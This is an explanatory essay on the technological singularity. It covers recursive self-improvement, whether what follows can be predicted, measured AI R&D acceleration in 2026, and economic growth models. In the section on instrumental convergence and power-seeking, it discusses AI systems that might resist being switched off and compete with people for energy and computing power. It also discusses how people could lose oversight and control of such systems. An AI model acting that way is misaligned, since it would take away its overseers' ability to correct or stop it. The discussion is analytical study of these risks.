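# Predicting the Social Consequences of a Technological Singularity, and Whether Anyone Could Understand or Govern It

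## What a technological singularity is and what is disputed about it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines drive progress faster than people can predict and control it. Most accounts start with engineers building an AI system that does AI research well. That system helps build a better one, which does the same in turn, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. If the loop produces a rapid, accelerating rise in AI ability, the result is called an intelligence explosion. Its end point would be a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

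People disagree about almost every step of that account: whether the loop would run away, what society would look like afterwards, whether anyone could follow what the machines were doing, and whether people could still govern them. They also disagree about the date. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way, and Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) soon disputed his claim.

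### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, for instance by growing without limit. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the ever faster pace of technology, which seemed to them to be approaching a singularity in human history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In Ulam's account, von Neumann named no cause beyond technical progress in general and did not mention thinking machines.

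The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause for a singularity in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought that someone would more likely than not build one before 2000.

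An intelligence explosion requires each doubling of machine ability to take less time than the one before, and this has to continue for a considerable time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. The total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds two, so in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into two years. No physical system can do that, and a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow progress long before the two years were up. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential, which is very fast but never becomes infinite. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the growth rate falls. Good's famous passage gives no argument that the doublings would keep getting shorter.

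*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combined the two ideas. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity. Without them, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He listed four routes to such minds: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described the singularity as the point at which people must discard their old models of the world, which made ignorance part of the idea.

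Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. If designing ever more complex hardware proved too hard to automate, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s. There would be very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. He thought people might remember this period as a golden age.

### Three claims inside one word

By the end of the 1990s the term had more than one meaning, sometimes within a single author's work. Commenting on Vinge's essay in 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims: very fast change, which he called "verticality"; superintelligence; and unpredictability, meaning that people cannot know in advance what a superintelligence would do or what would follow from it. Bostrom noted that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether a world with only two of them would count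 as a singularity.

Rapid progress, superintelligence and unpredictability can each occur without the others. Bostrom's example of rapid progress without superintelligence was mature nanotechnology, the ability to manufacture almost anything molecule by molecule. He expected it to make technical progress very fast by the standards of his day, though human designers would still need years to work out how to make most products with it. Conversely, a laboratory might build a system that out-thinks every scientist alive, but its new drugs would still need years of clinical trials and its new power stations would still need concrete and permits. The future can be unpredictable even without advanced machines, since it is already hard to predict which party will be in office twenty years from now.

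Bostrom doubted that a singularity would be unpredictable even if the other two claims were true. He argued that people would build the first superintelligence and might be able to shape its values, and that an observer could use those values to predict something about where the world was heading. He also disliked including unpredictability in the definition, because someone convinced that nothing can be known about the outcome has no reason to try to improve it.

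These claims should be kept separate because evidence for one may not support the others. Evidence that AI research has sped up, for example, supports a claim about speed. It doesn't settle whether superintelligence will follow, and it has almost no bearing on whether the consequences can be known.

### Unpredictability, opacity, incomprehensibility and loss of control

"We won't know what it's doing" can mean several different things, and they call for different remedies.

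People can understand how something works without being able to predict what it will do in the future. Meteorologists understand rain very well, for example, but they cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next summer.

Reasoning is opaque when it stays hidden because people lack the tools or access to examine it. For example, a bank may turn down a loan without explanation, even though the applicant could follow the reasons if the clerk handed over the file. Better tools or a right of access would, at least in principle, reveal the reasoning.

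Reasoning is incomprehensible if people could not follow it even with full access to it. A dog at the vet can see the needle and the vial, but no further access would help it understand what a vaccine is. Vinge drew a related distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind. With enough patience, a person might follow a record of the fast mind's thoughts, but perhaps not a record of the other's. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog, however much it was sped up, would add up to any human insight.

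Losing control means losing the power to change what happens, and people can lose it even when they fully understand what is happening. A lorry driver whose brakes fail on a hill understands the fault and can foresee the crash, but cannot stop the lorry.

Researchers disagree about which of these troubles applies to present AI. The leading systems are neural networks, large webs of simple numerical units whose settings come from training rather than from a programmer. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the apparently tangled workings of these networks follow a logic that researchers have been misreading. For example, one unit that responded to both cars and cats was in fact responding to a V shape common to both. If Cammarata is right, much of the difficulty is opacity. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the case little more than a hunch.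 Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports both views in its summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

Checking that a result is correct can sometimes substitute for understanding how someone reached it, and may be far easier. A householder can tell that a new key opens the door while knowing nothing about locks. How much checking can achieve depends on the capability gap, the difference in ability between an AI system and the people who oversee it. Oversight is the power of people to observe, judge and correct what an AI system does. A company's engineers might have plenty of oversight while the public has none, so democratic control is a separate concept, the power of citizens, through institutions they can change, to decide how AI is built and used. People can also lose control gradually. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and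 the state as AI replaces human participation in them.

### Where recursive self-improvement stood in late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI system had yet designed and built its own successor without people, and that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. The leading developers had a partial loop, in which AI did a large share of the work and people chose the direction. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But the goal and scoring in that test are fixed in advance, and Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and its researchers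 in choosing goals.

OpenAI described a similar division of labour in September, with people still setting priorities and judging which results to pursue. The company said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its target of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

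The best-known outside measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half its attempts. METR (2026) found that the leading models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows roughly threefold a year at the first rate and roughly tenfold at the newer one. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

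METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double deserves more trust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that the reanalysis did not test.

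A larger doubt is whether the gains extend to tasks that a computer cannot check. Epoch AI, a research group, found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify answers automatically and developers can therefore train a model by rewarding correct ones. Much research cannot be checked this way. METR's update included some tasks of that sort. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

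Figures from inside the companies also show less capability than the benchmark suggests. In November OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) covered the tasks that its own researchers hand to AI agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the work on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for users. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a time horizon as a description of the work agents can do in a real job. It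 is weaker evidence against the trend, because researchers choose what to delegate and may well hand over harder or vaguer work as the agents improve.

It is harder to establish whether all this has made AI progress itself faster, and the evidence conflicts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work by METR staff at the company, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Alternative analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR's staff included models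 from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to an October article in Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Yet at the end of November The News International quoted the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have used the term to mean any use of AI in building AI, which would remove most of the contradiction.

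Even if METR's doubling is real, it would not amount to an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, broke the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort yields better AI. Davidson judged the first link much stronger than he had thought. The second link was the weak point, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra labour may add little once that runs short. A twofold speed-up without a matching increase in computing power rules out the view that such a shortage limits progress immediately, but it could still do so later. Davidson concluded that it "could go either way". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was more alarmed by the same assessment. He saw no clear bottleneck and thought a naive extrapolation put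 full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson's reading fits the evidence better, because a single doubling under one set of conditions cannot show how the loop would behave without people in it.

### Three questions and the evidence for each

People disagree about whether anyone can forecast what a singularity would do to society, and whether the effects would be good or bad. Theory can test whether prediction is possible in principle. Economic models derive effects on growth and wages from stated assumptions, and are about as reliable as those assumptions. Earlier technological upheavals show how societies have coped with rapid change, but none involved machines more intelligent than people. Surveys record what experts expect, and forecasting contests show how often such expectations have proved correct. Written scenarios can identify possibilities that nobody had considered,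 but they do not show that those possibilities are likely.

Three kinds of work bear on whether the workings of a superintelligence would be beyond human understanding. Theorists have to define what "beyond" could mean. Experiments can have people or weaker AI models judge stronger models, but only across the capability gaps that exist today. Research on current systems shows how much of the present difficulty in understanding them comes from opacity that better tools can remove.

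What would either answer mean for oversight and democratic control? Political theory addresses whether citizens can consent to decisions they cannot understand, a problem that courts, central banks and doctors raised long before AI. The record of governments, companies and the public shows what they have done so far, under much milder pressure than a singularity would bring.

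## Theory: can anyone predict what follows a singularity?

### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge first ran into the problem of an unknowable future when writing fiction. He wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and once tried a similar story. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a far cleverer character would do. By 1993 Vinge thought all serious science-fiction writers had this trouble. The more carefully they extrapolated technology, the more they felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer.

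His argument for the wall has four steps:

1. Natural selection has to try out each change in the real world. Humans can imagine the results of an action beforehand, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster.
2. Machines with greater than human intelligence would run such simulations faster still, and progress would speed up accordingly.
3. That progress would include building even more intelligent machines, at shorter and shorter intervals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might arrive within a century.
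4. The change would be as great as the one that separated humans from other animals, so people would have to discard their existing models of the world.

The first three steps are about speed. Speed leaves people less time to react, but a fast process can still be predictable. The claim that the future is unknowable rests on the fourth step, which Vinge supported only by comparison with the rise of humankind. He admitted that for the months after the event he had "only analogies to point to". He also made some forecasts about the period after the singularity, including that there would still be plenty of uses for machines of roughly human ability.

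### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to support the claim with a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, they could make the same decisions by doing whatever they predicted it would do. They would therefore be as intelligent as the machine. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no one can accurately predict every decision it makes.

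Yampolskiy's proof shows only that nobody can predict every decision a superintelligence makes, so everybody will get at least one wrong. Someone who foresaw 999 decisions out of 1,000 would not contradict it, and Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can do better than chance. He also suggests that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence, but he offers this as a rule of thumb, and the proof doesn't depend on it.

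The proof also covers only particular actions. Yampolskiy agrees that people can often predict the overall result of what an intelligent system does, much as they can predict the outcome of a physical process without following each atom. Whether most adults will have paid work twenty years after a singularity is an overall result, so the proof doesn't show that it is unpredictable.

Even for actions, the argument holds only under some conditions. Greater intelligence brings no advantage in a very simple setting. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the game. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, and human society is certainly one of them. A reader's comment on that entry points out that a person with pencil and paper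 could work through every calculation of a chess program and arrive at its exact move, though this would take far too long to be useful. The principle is therefore about people working unaided and at a useful speed. It would also fail for a machine that truthfully announced its plans, because anyone could then predict its actions without becoming any cleverer.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. Engineers can still prove that a particular program has a given property, and they do so for some railway and aircraft software.

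Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe because it will always be unpredictable. His proof alone doesn't support this. Airline passengers can't predict every movement of the pilot's hands, but they only need the plane to land safely. His conclusion is stronger where a single unforeseen action could be a disaster, which is hard to rule out for a very powerful system.

### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

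People who face a more capable agent may become less sure of its next action but more sure of the final result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has written about this state of mind since 2008, and it is now called "Vingean uncertainty". The online encyclopaedia Arbital explains it using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Suppose an amateur is playing chess against Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. The amateur has no idea which it will choose, so he gives each a 5% chance. He would make the same forecast for RandomBlue, a player that picks its moves by rolling a 20-sided die, but he would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

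A simplified calculation shows how both expectations can be reasonable. Assume that every position has exactly one good move among the 20, that the amateur can't tell which it is, and that Deep Blue always finds it. RandomBlue finds it one time in 20, so its chance of finding it every time over 40 moves is 1 in 20⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵². The 5% figures reflect only the amateur's ignorance of which move is good. They leave out the fact that Deep Blue's choice, unlike a die roll, depends on which move is good.

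If the amateur gives every move a 5% chance, no move surprises her more than another. Suppose instead that she knows enough chess to put 30% on a sensible capture and 1% on a move that seems to throw away a rook, and that RandomBlue draws its moves with these same odds. If RandomBlue gives up the rook, it did so by chance, and the move is probably as bad as it looks, which is good for her. Deep Blue would give up the rook only after comparing the sacrifice with the capture and scoring the sacrifice higher, so she has probably missed something and her position is worse than she thought. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Expected Creative Surprises* that the more a stronger player's move surprised him, the more confident he became of losing. One of his readers pointed out that surprise means the opposite when the opponent plays at random.

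### What a forecaster has to know

The amateur can predict the result because she knows that Deep Blue is programmed to win. Yudkowsky (2008) makes this condition explicit in *Belief in Intelligence*, using the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. To do so, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

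The forecast fails without the first of these. A skilled kidnapper would also reliably reach his destination, but the passenger would not know where it was. More skill would make the arrival more certain but the destination no easier to guess. A passenger who mistook the kidnapper for a friend would be worse off, because he would confidently predict the wrong place.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* compared the driver to a thermostat. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone who knows the setting can predict the temperature. Someone who doesn't know the setting could work it out by watching the room for a week. Watching the outcomes an AI system produces might likewise reveal its goal.

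Past behaviour may not be enough, though, to predict what an agent will do when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict from past behaviour alone. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer knows that it aims for the best average result. In the existing records, treatment A succeeds in 40% of patients and treatment B in 60%. The AI then has to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different models of the disease fit the old records perfectly. Under one model, treatment A would succeed in 20% of these new patients and treatment B in 80%. Under the other, A would succeed in 80% and B in 40%. The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will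 choose, even though its goal is known.

Bellot and colleagues also proved that an observer can sometimes rule out particular decisions. This is easier when the new conditions were common in the old data, but a singularity would produce many that were rare or absent in it. Their limit applies to observers who see only the AI's behaviour. Builders who could read its internal model might do much better.

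Society is also harder to predict than a chess game because it has billions of players instead of two. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that widespread use of capable AI creates situations that no past data can contain, because people and other machines know about the new systems and adapt to them. Knowing everyone's goals may not be enough to predict the outcome either. If ten thousand drivers set out for the airport at once, they may all miss the flights they meant to catch. The lack of precedent is a serious objection to extrapolating from data, but it has less force against forecasts based on theory, since a traffic engineer can foresee that jam without having observed it.

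### Instrumental convergence

A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's final goals may still be able to predict some of its methods. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a machine that counts the grains of sand on a beach and one that calculates the digits of pi have unrelated goals, but both need electricity and computing power. Both will also get more done if nobody switches them off or gives them a different goal.

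Researchers disagree about how much this allows anyone to predict. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asked whether an agent with unknown goals would tend to choose power. He represented ignorance of its goals by assigning values to outcomes at random, favouring none in advance. He found "an element of truth" in the thesis that agents would tend to choose power, but he also proved that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power unless its goals are known. For example, a shipping fleet and a television network both give their owner power, but which gives more depends on whether the owner wants to move grain or win an election.

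Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This is because, if one option would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked, no possible goal could make another option better.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival needs a strong version of the thesis, and he argues that neither the informal defences nor the mathematical theorems establish it. The theorems depend on fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals or its surroundings, as Tarsney also points out. A means can also be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it whatever the consequences, just as more money would help most people with most of their aims but few of them rob banks to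 get it.

Instrumental convergence is therefore only a partial substitute for knowing machines' goals when forecasting society. It gives some reason to expect that machines with unknown goals would compete with people for energy and computing power and resist attempts to switch them off. It doesn't indicate what they would do with the energy, or whether they would leave people enough to live on.

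### Hanson's fog and Bostrom's builders

Critics had begun to question Vinge's claim that no one can see past a singularity long before most of this work. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did so (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Hanson himself saw no sharp horizon. He wrote that new kinds of mind might "somewhat thicken the fog" that always hides the future, but the view would fade gradually, as it does now. He also rejected Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, and he doubted that Vinge really believed in a total barrier, since Vinge so enjoyed speculating about what lay behind it.

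Forecasts beyond a singularity are worth making only if it is a fog rather than a wall, and even then their margins of error widen the further ahead they reach. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the exchange, gave one reason to prefer the fog. As Yampolskiy quotes him, people can at least use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. For example, if nothing can travel faster than light, a superintelligence can't either. But this argument is weakest on the questions that matter most for society. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which people forecast badly even today.

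Vinge partly conceded in his reply to Hanson, defending a "mild form" of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress in the past. This form is hard to distinguish from the claim that prediction would simply be more difficult. His intuition still favoured the stronger form, but he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and had come to find a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

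In the same exchange, Bostrom objects that total unpredictability would remove any reason to try to steer the future. That is a good reason to hope the future is partly predictable, and to check before giving up, but it is not evidence that the future is predictable.

Bostrom also argued that the builders' values would be a guide to the future, because a superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values. He thought that only a fairly small number of values were plausible. The superintelligence would move the world towards the state that best satisfied its values, so a forecaster would only have to choose among a few possible futures. He conceded that it might be hard to work out what such a state would look like. For example, a machine might aim to create as much pleasure as possible without anyone knowing what arrangement of matter would do that.

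All this assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom treated failure as the result of a serious mistake. In a 2012 paper he was more cautious, and made the forecast conditional on the designers' success. He also argued there that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, a machine wouldn't correct a mistaken goal merely by becoming more intelligent. He added that instilling a chosen goal might not be easy in practice.

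Suppose a forecaster knows exactly what the builders want and gives them a 70% chance of instilling it in the machine. The other 30% of the forecast depends on whatever goals the machine acquired by accident, and the builders' wishes are a poor guide to those. A partial failure, such as a machine that cared about human comfort but not human choice, might create a world that the builders never wanted but that still reflected some of their intentions. Even complete success would leave open whose values the builders had used, and what would happen if rival laboratories succeeded with different ones. Bostrom's reply does defeat the claim that nothing at all can be known, but the resulting forecast is only as reliable as the engineers' ability to give the machine the goals they intend.

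### Deciding what to do now

Vinge thought people could set the "initial conditions" of a singularity, though he compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may be unclear which push is the right one. Vinding (2022), in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, argues that such doubts are easy to exaggerate. Chess players can't foresee how a game will go, but they know it is usually wise not to lose pieces. Politicians can plan a sensible campaign without knowing how it will unfold, and engineers can prepare for problems they haven't identified.

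These examples all have narrow aims, and Vinding accepts that uncertainty about strategy grows when the aim is to benefit everyone over a very long time, though he thinks it remains smaller than uncertainty about outcomes. He notes that in many video games, strategies such as collecting resources, learning more and strengthening one's position would remain among the best however large the game became. His own aim is to reduce suffering, so he recommends building a movement, persuading people to care more about suffering, and promoting cooperation. He acknowledges that strategies that look promising could prove harmful, but points out that excessive hesitation has drawbacks too.

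Vinding is right that one kind of uncertainty can exist without the other. If an action improves matters in every plausible future, it is worth taking whatever the probabilities are. But his examples make such actions look easier to find than they are. Chess advice is reliable because the rules are fixed and players have tested it in millions of games, whereas no one has experienced a singularity. Some of the advice from games might even do harm. For example, a country that strengthened its position by racing to build superintelligence could leave its engineers too little time to get the machine's values right.

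Cooperation between governments seems fairly safe, since it would probably help whether the builders were about to succeed or to fail. Slowing AI development is a harder choice, because it would help if the builders needed more time but do harm if the delay let a less careful developer take the lead. Anyone deciding whether to slow down still has to judge which is more likely.

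## Economic models: growth, wages and who owns the gains

Economists who study the singularity usually ask what would happen to output, wages and profits if machines could do a growing share of the work, rather than try to predict what a superintelligence would decide. They use models, which are sets of equations whose results follow from stated assumptions, so a reader who doubts a result can check the assumptions behind it.

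### A growth equation that reaches infinity

Let Y be output, the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The simplest model of a singularity is one equation for how fast Y rises:

dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵉ

Here a is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and e measures how much a larger economy speeds up its own growth. If e is zero, growth is exponential. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, perhaps because a richer economy can pay for more research. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

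Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years, which is close to the world economy's present pace. With e = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last: 20 years, then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. These add up to 40 years, after which output is infinite. With e = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last (20 years, then 14.1, 10, 7.1 and so on), and the total is about 68 years. In general, if the first doubling takes T years, output becomes infinite after T/(1 − 2⁻ᵉ) years. This total depends heavily on e, and with e = 0.1 it is about 300 years.

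The infinity marks the point where the model fails and isn't a forecast. With e = 1, output would reach 400 times its starting level about five weeks before the final date, and 4,000 times its starting level about four days before. The economy would have to grow tenfold in a month, and nobody can build factories and power stations that fast. Some physical limit would have slowed growth well before then, but the equation doesn't show when, so growth might level off after three doublings or after ten.

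World population once followed a curve of this kind. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the curve and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate began falling about a decade later.

### Does more intelligence mean faster growth?

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the same equation to technology. Let A be the stock of useful ideas. If AI does all the research, then in the simplest case dA/dt = A¹⁺ᵠ, where φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. If φ is above zero, technology and output both become infinite at a finite date. If φ is below zero, the growth rate of technology falls as ideas accumulate. The paper also describes a milder explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. This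 can happen when machines do all the work of producing goods and technology keeps improving at a steady rate.

Hanson had already questioned the link between intelligence and growth in his 1998 reply to Vinge. Cleverer or faster minds make some kinds of work cheaper, so output jumps once, but it needn't grow any faster afterwards. For example, a firm that buys software to do its monthly accounts in an hour saves most of its accountants' wages. The next year the accounts still take an hour, so the firm's costs don't fall any further. Hanson also pointed out that average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, and that computers had made engineers far more productive without accelerating progress in computer chips. People had made the easiest improvements first, leaving the harder ones.

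Whether Hanson is right depends on the value of e in the growth equation. If e is zero, a sudden 10% jump in output leaves the growth rate unchanged. If e is 1, the jump raises the growth rate by a tenth, and output becomes infinite in about 36 years instead of 40. Hanson accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, but this process would have been going on for millennia, and a jump caused by AI would be one more step in it.

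His objection defeats any argument that infers an explosion from a single improvement in machine intelligence. It has less force against recursive self-improvement, which would be a series of jumps. The outcome would then depend on whether each jump makes the next one come sooner. Aghion and colleagues note that innovation seems to be getting harder on average, which suggests a low φ. Part of the reason may be that human researchers have ever more to learn before they can contribute, and an AI system might not have that problem. But if the reason is that the easy discoveries come first, AI would be better at finding those that remain but, like a better fisherman, "would not change what is in the pond".

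### Bottlenecks

The steps that AI can't speed up limit how much faster a whole process can run. Suppose a company takes 1,000 days to develop a medicine, including 100 spent waiting to see how patients respond. If AI does the other 900 days' work 100 times faster, that work takes 9 days and the whole project takes 109, about 9.2 times faster than before. Even if the other work took no time, the project would still take 100 days, only 10 times faster than before.

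The same thing can happen to a whole economy if its tasks depend on one another. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever is still slow and expensive to produce. William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. They end up doing almost everything, yet growth stays steady and workers still receive about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and costly. Wages rise with output, so even people who own no capital (machines, buildings, software and the like) share in the growth. But if machines take over tasks too fast compared with investment, capital owners' share of income can approach 100%.

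Bottlenecks could remain even if machines did everything. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated with them. Power stations have improved only modestly over the same period, because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used American data to estimate how strong these limits are. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If machines did all of its tasks with infinite productivity, total output would rise by only about 2%. Doing the same for half of all human work, which earns about a third of national income, would raise output by 18%. Both estimates depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can use more of one task to make up for less of another. The 18% figure assumes an elasticity of 0.3,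 which makes tasks hard to swap. At 0.75, the same automation would more than triple output.

They also simulated future growth. If AI continues the past trend across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

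The division of income in the long run depends on the last few tasks:

- If machines eventually do everything, the owners of capital receive all income.
- If human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, capital's share settles at about 36%.
- If 3% of tasks always need people, workers eventually receive almost everything, because what machines make becomes so cheap.

In the simulation based on American business, growth is almost identical in all three cases for the next 75 years. A lifetime of growth data might therefore not show whether people without capital would end up with most of the income or none of it. The estimates are also rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to work out which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call a "heroic measurement".

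### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) produces very different results. In this model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

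With its standard settings, the model also gives 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project had promised. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap, but take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also accept that the model may lack something investors know about, which the gap suggests at least as strongly. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

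Part of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti comes from the assumed elasticity. GATE's standard setting corresponds to about 0.6, and using that value in Jones and Tonetti's formula raises the gain from automating half of human work from 18% to about 87%. Nobody can yet measure the right value for an economy full of capable AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces much of the dispute to bottlenecks. Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

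GATE does not predict wages or who would gain. The accompanying technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), explains that the model has no wages or prices and represents everyone as a single household.

### Looking for a singularity in the statistics

An approaching economic singularity should produce some signs in economic data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) built a model in which the outcome depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. He then tested for signs such as faster productivity growth and a rise in capital's share of income, and concluded that the singularity was "not near". A commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, objected that the tests used a fairly small amount of short-term data.

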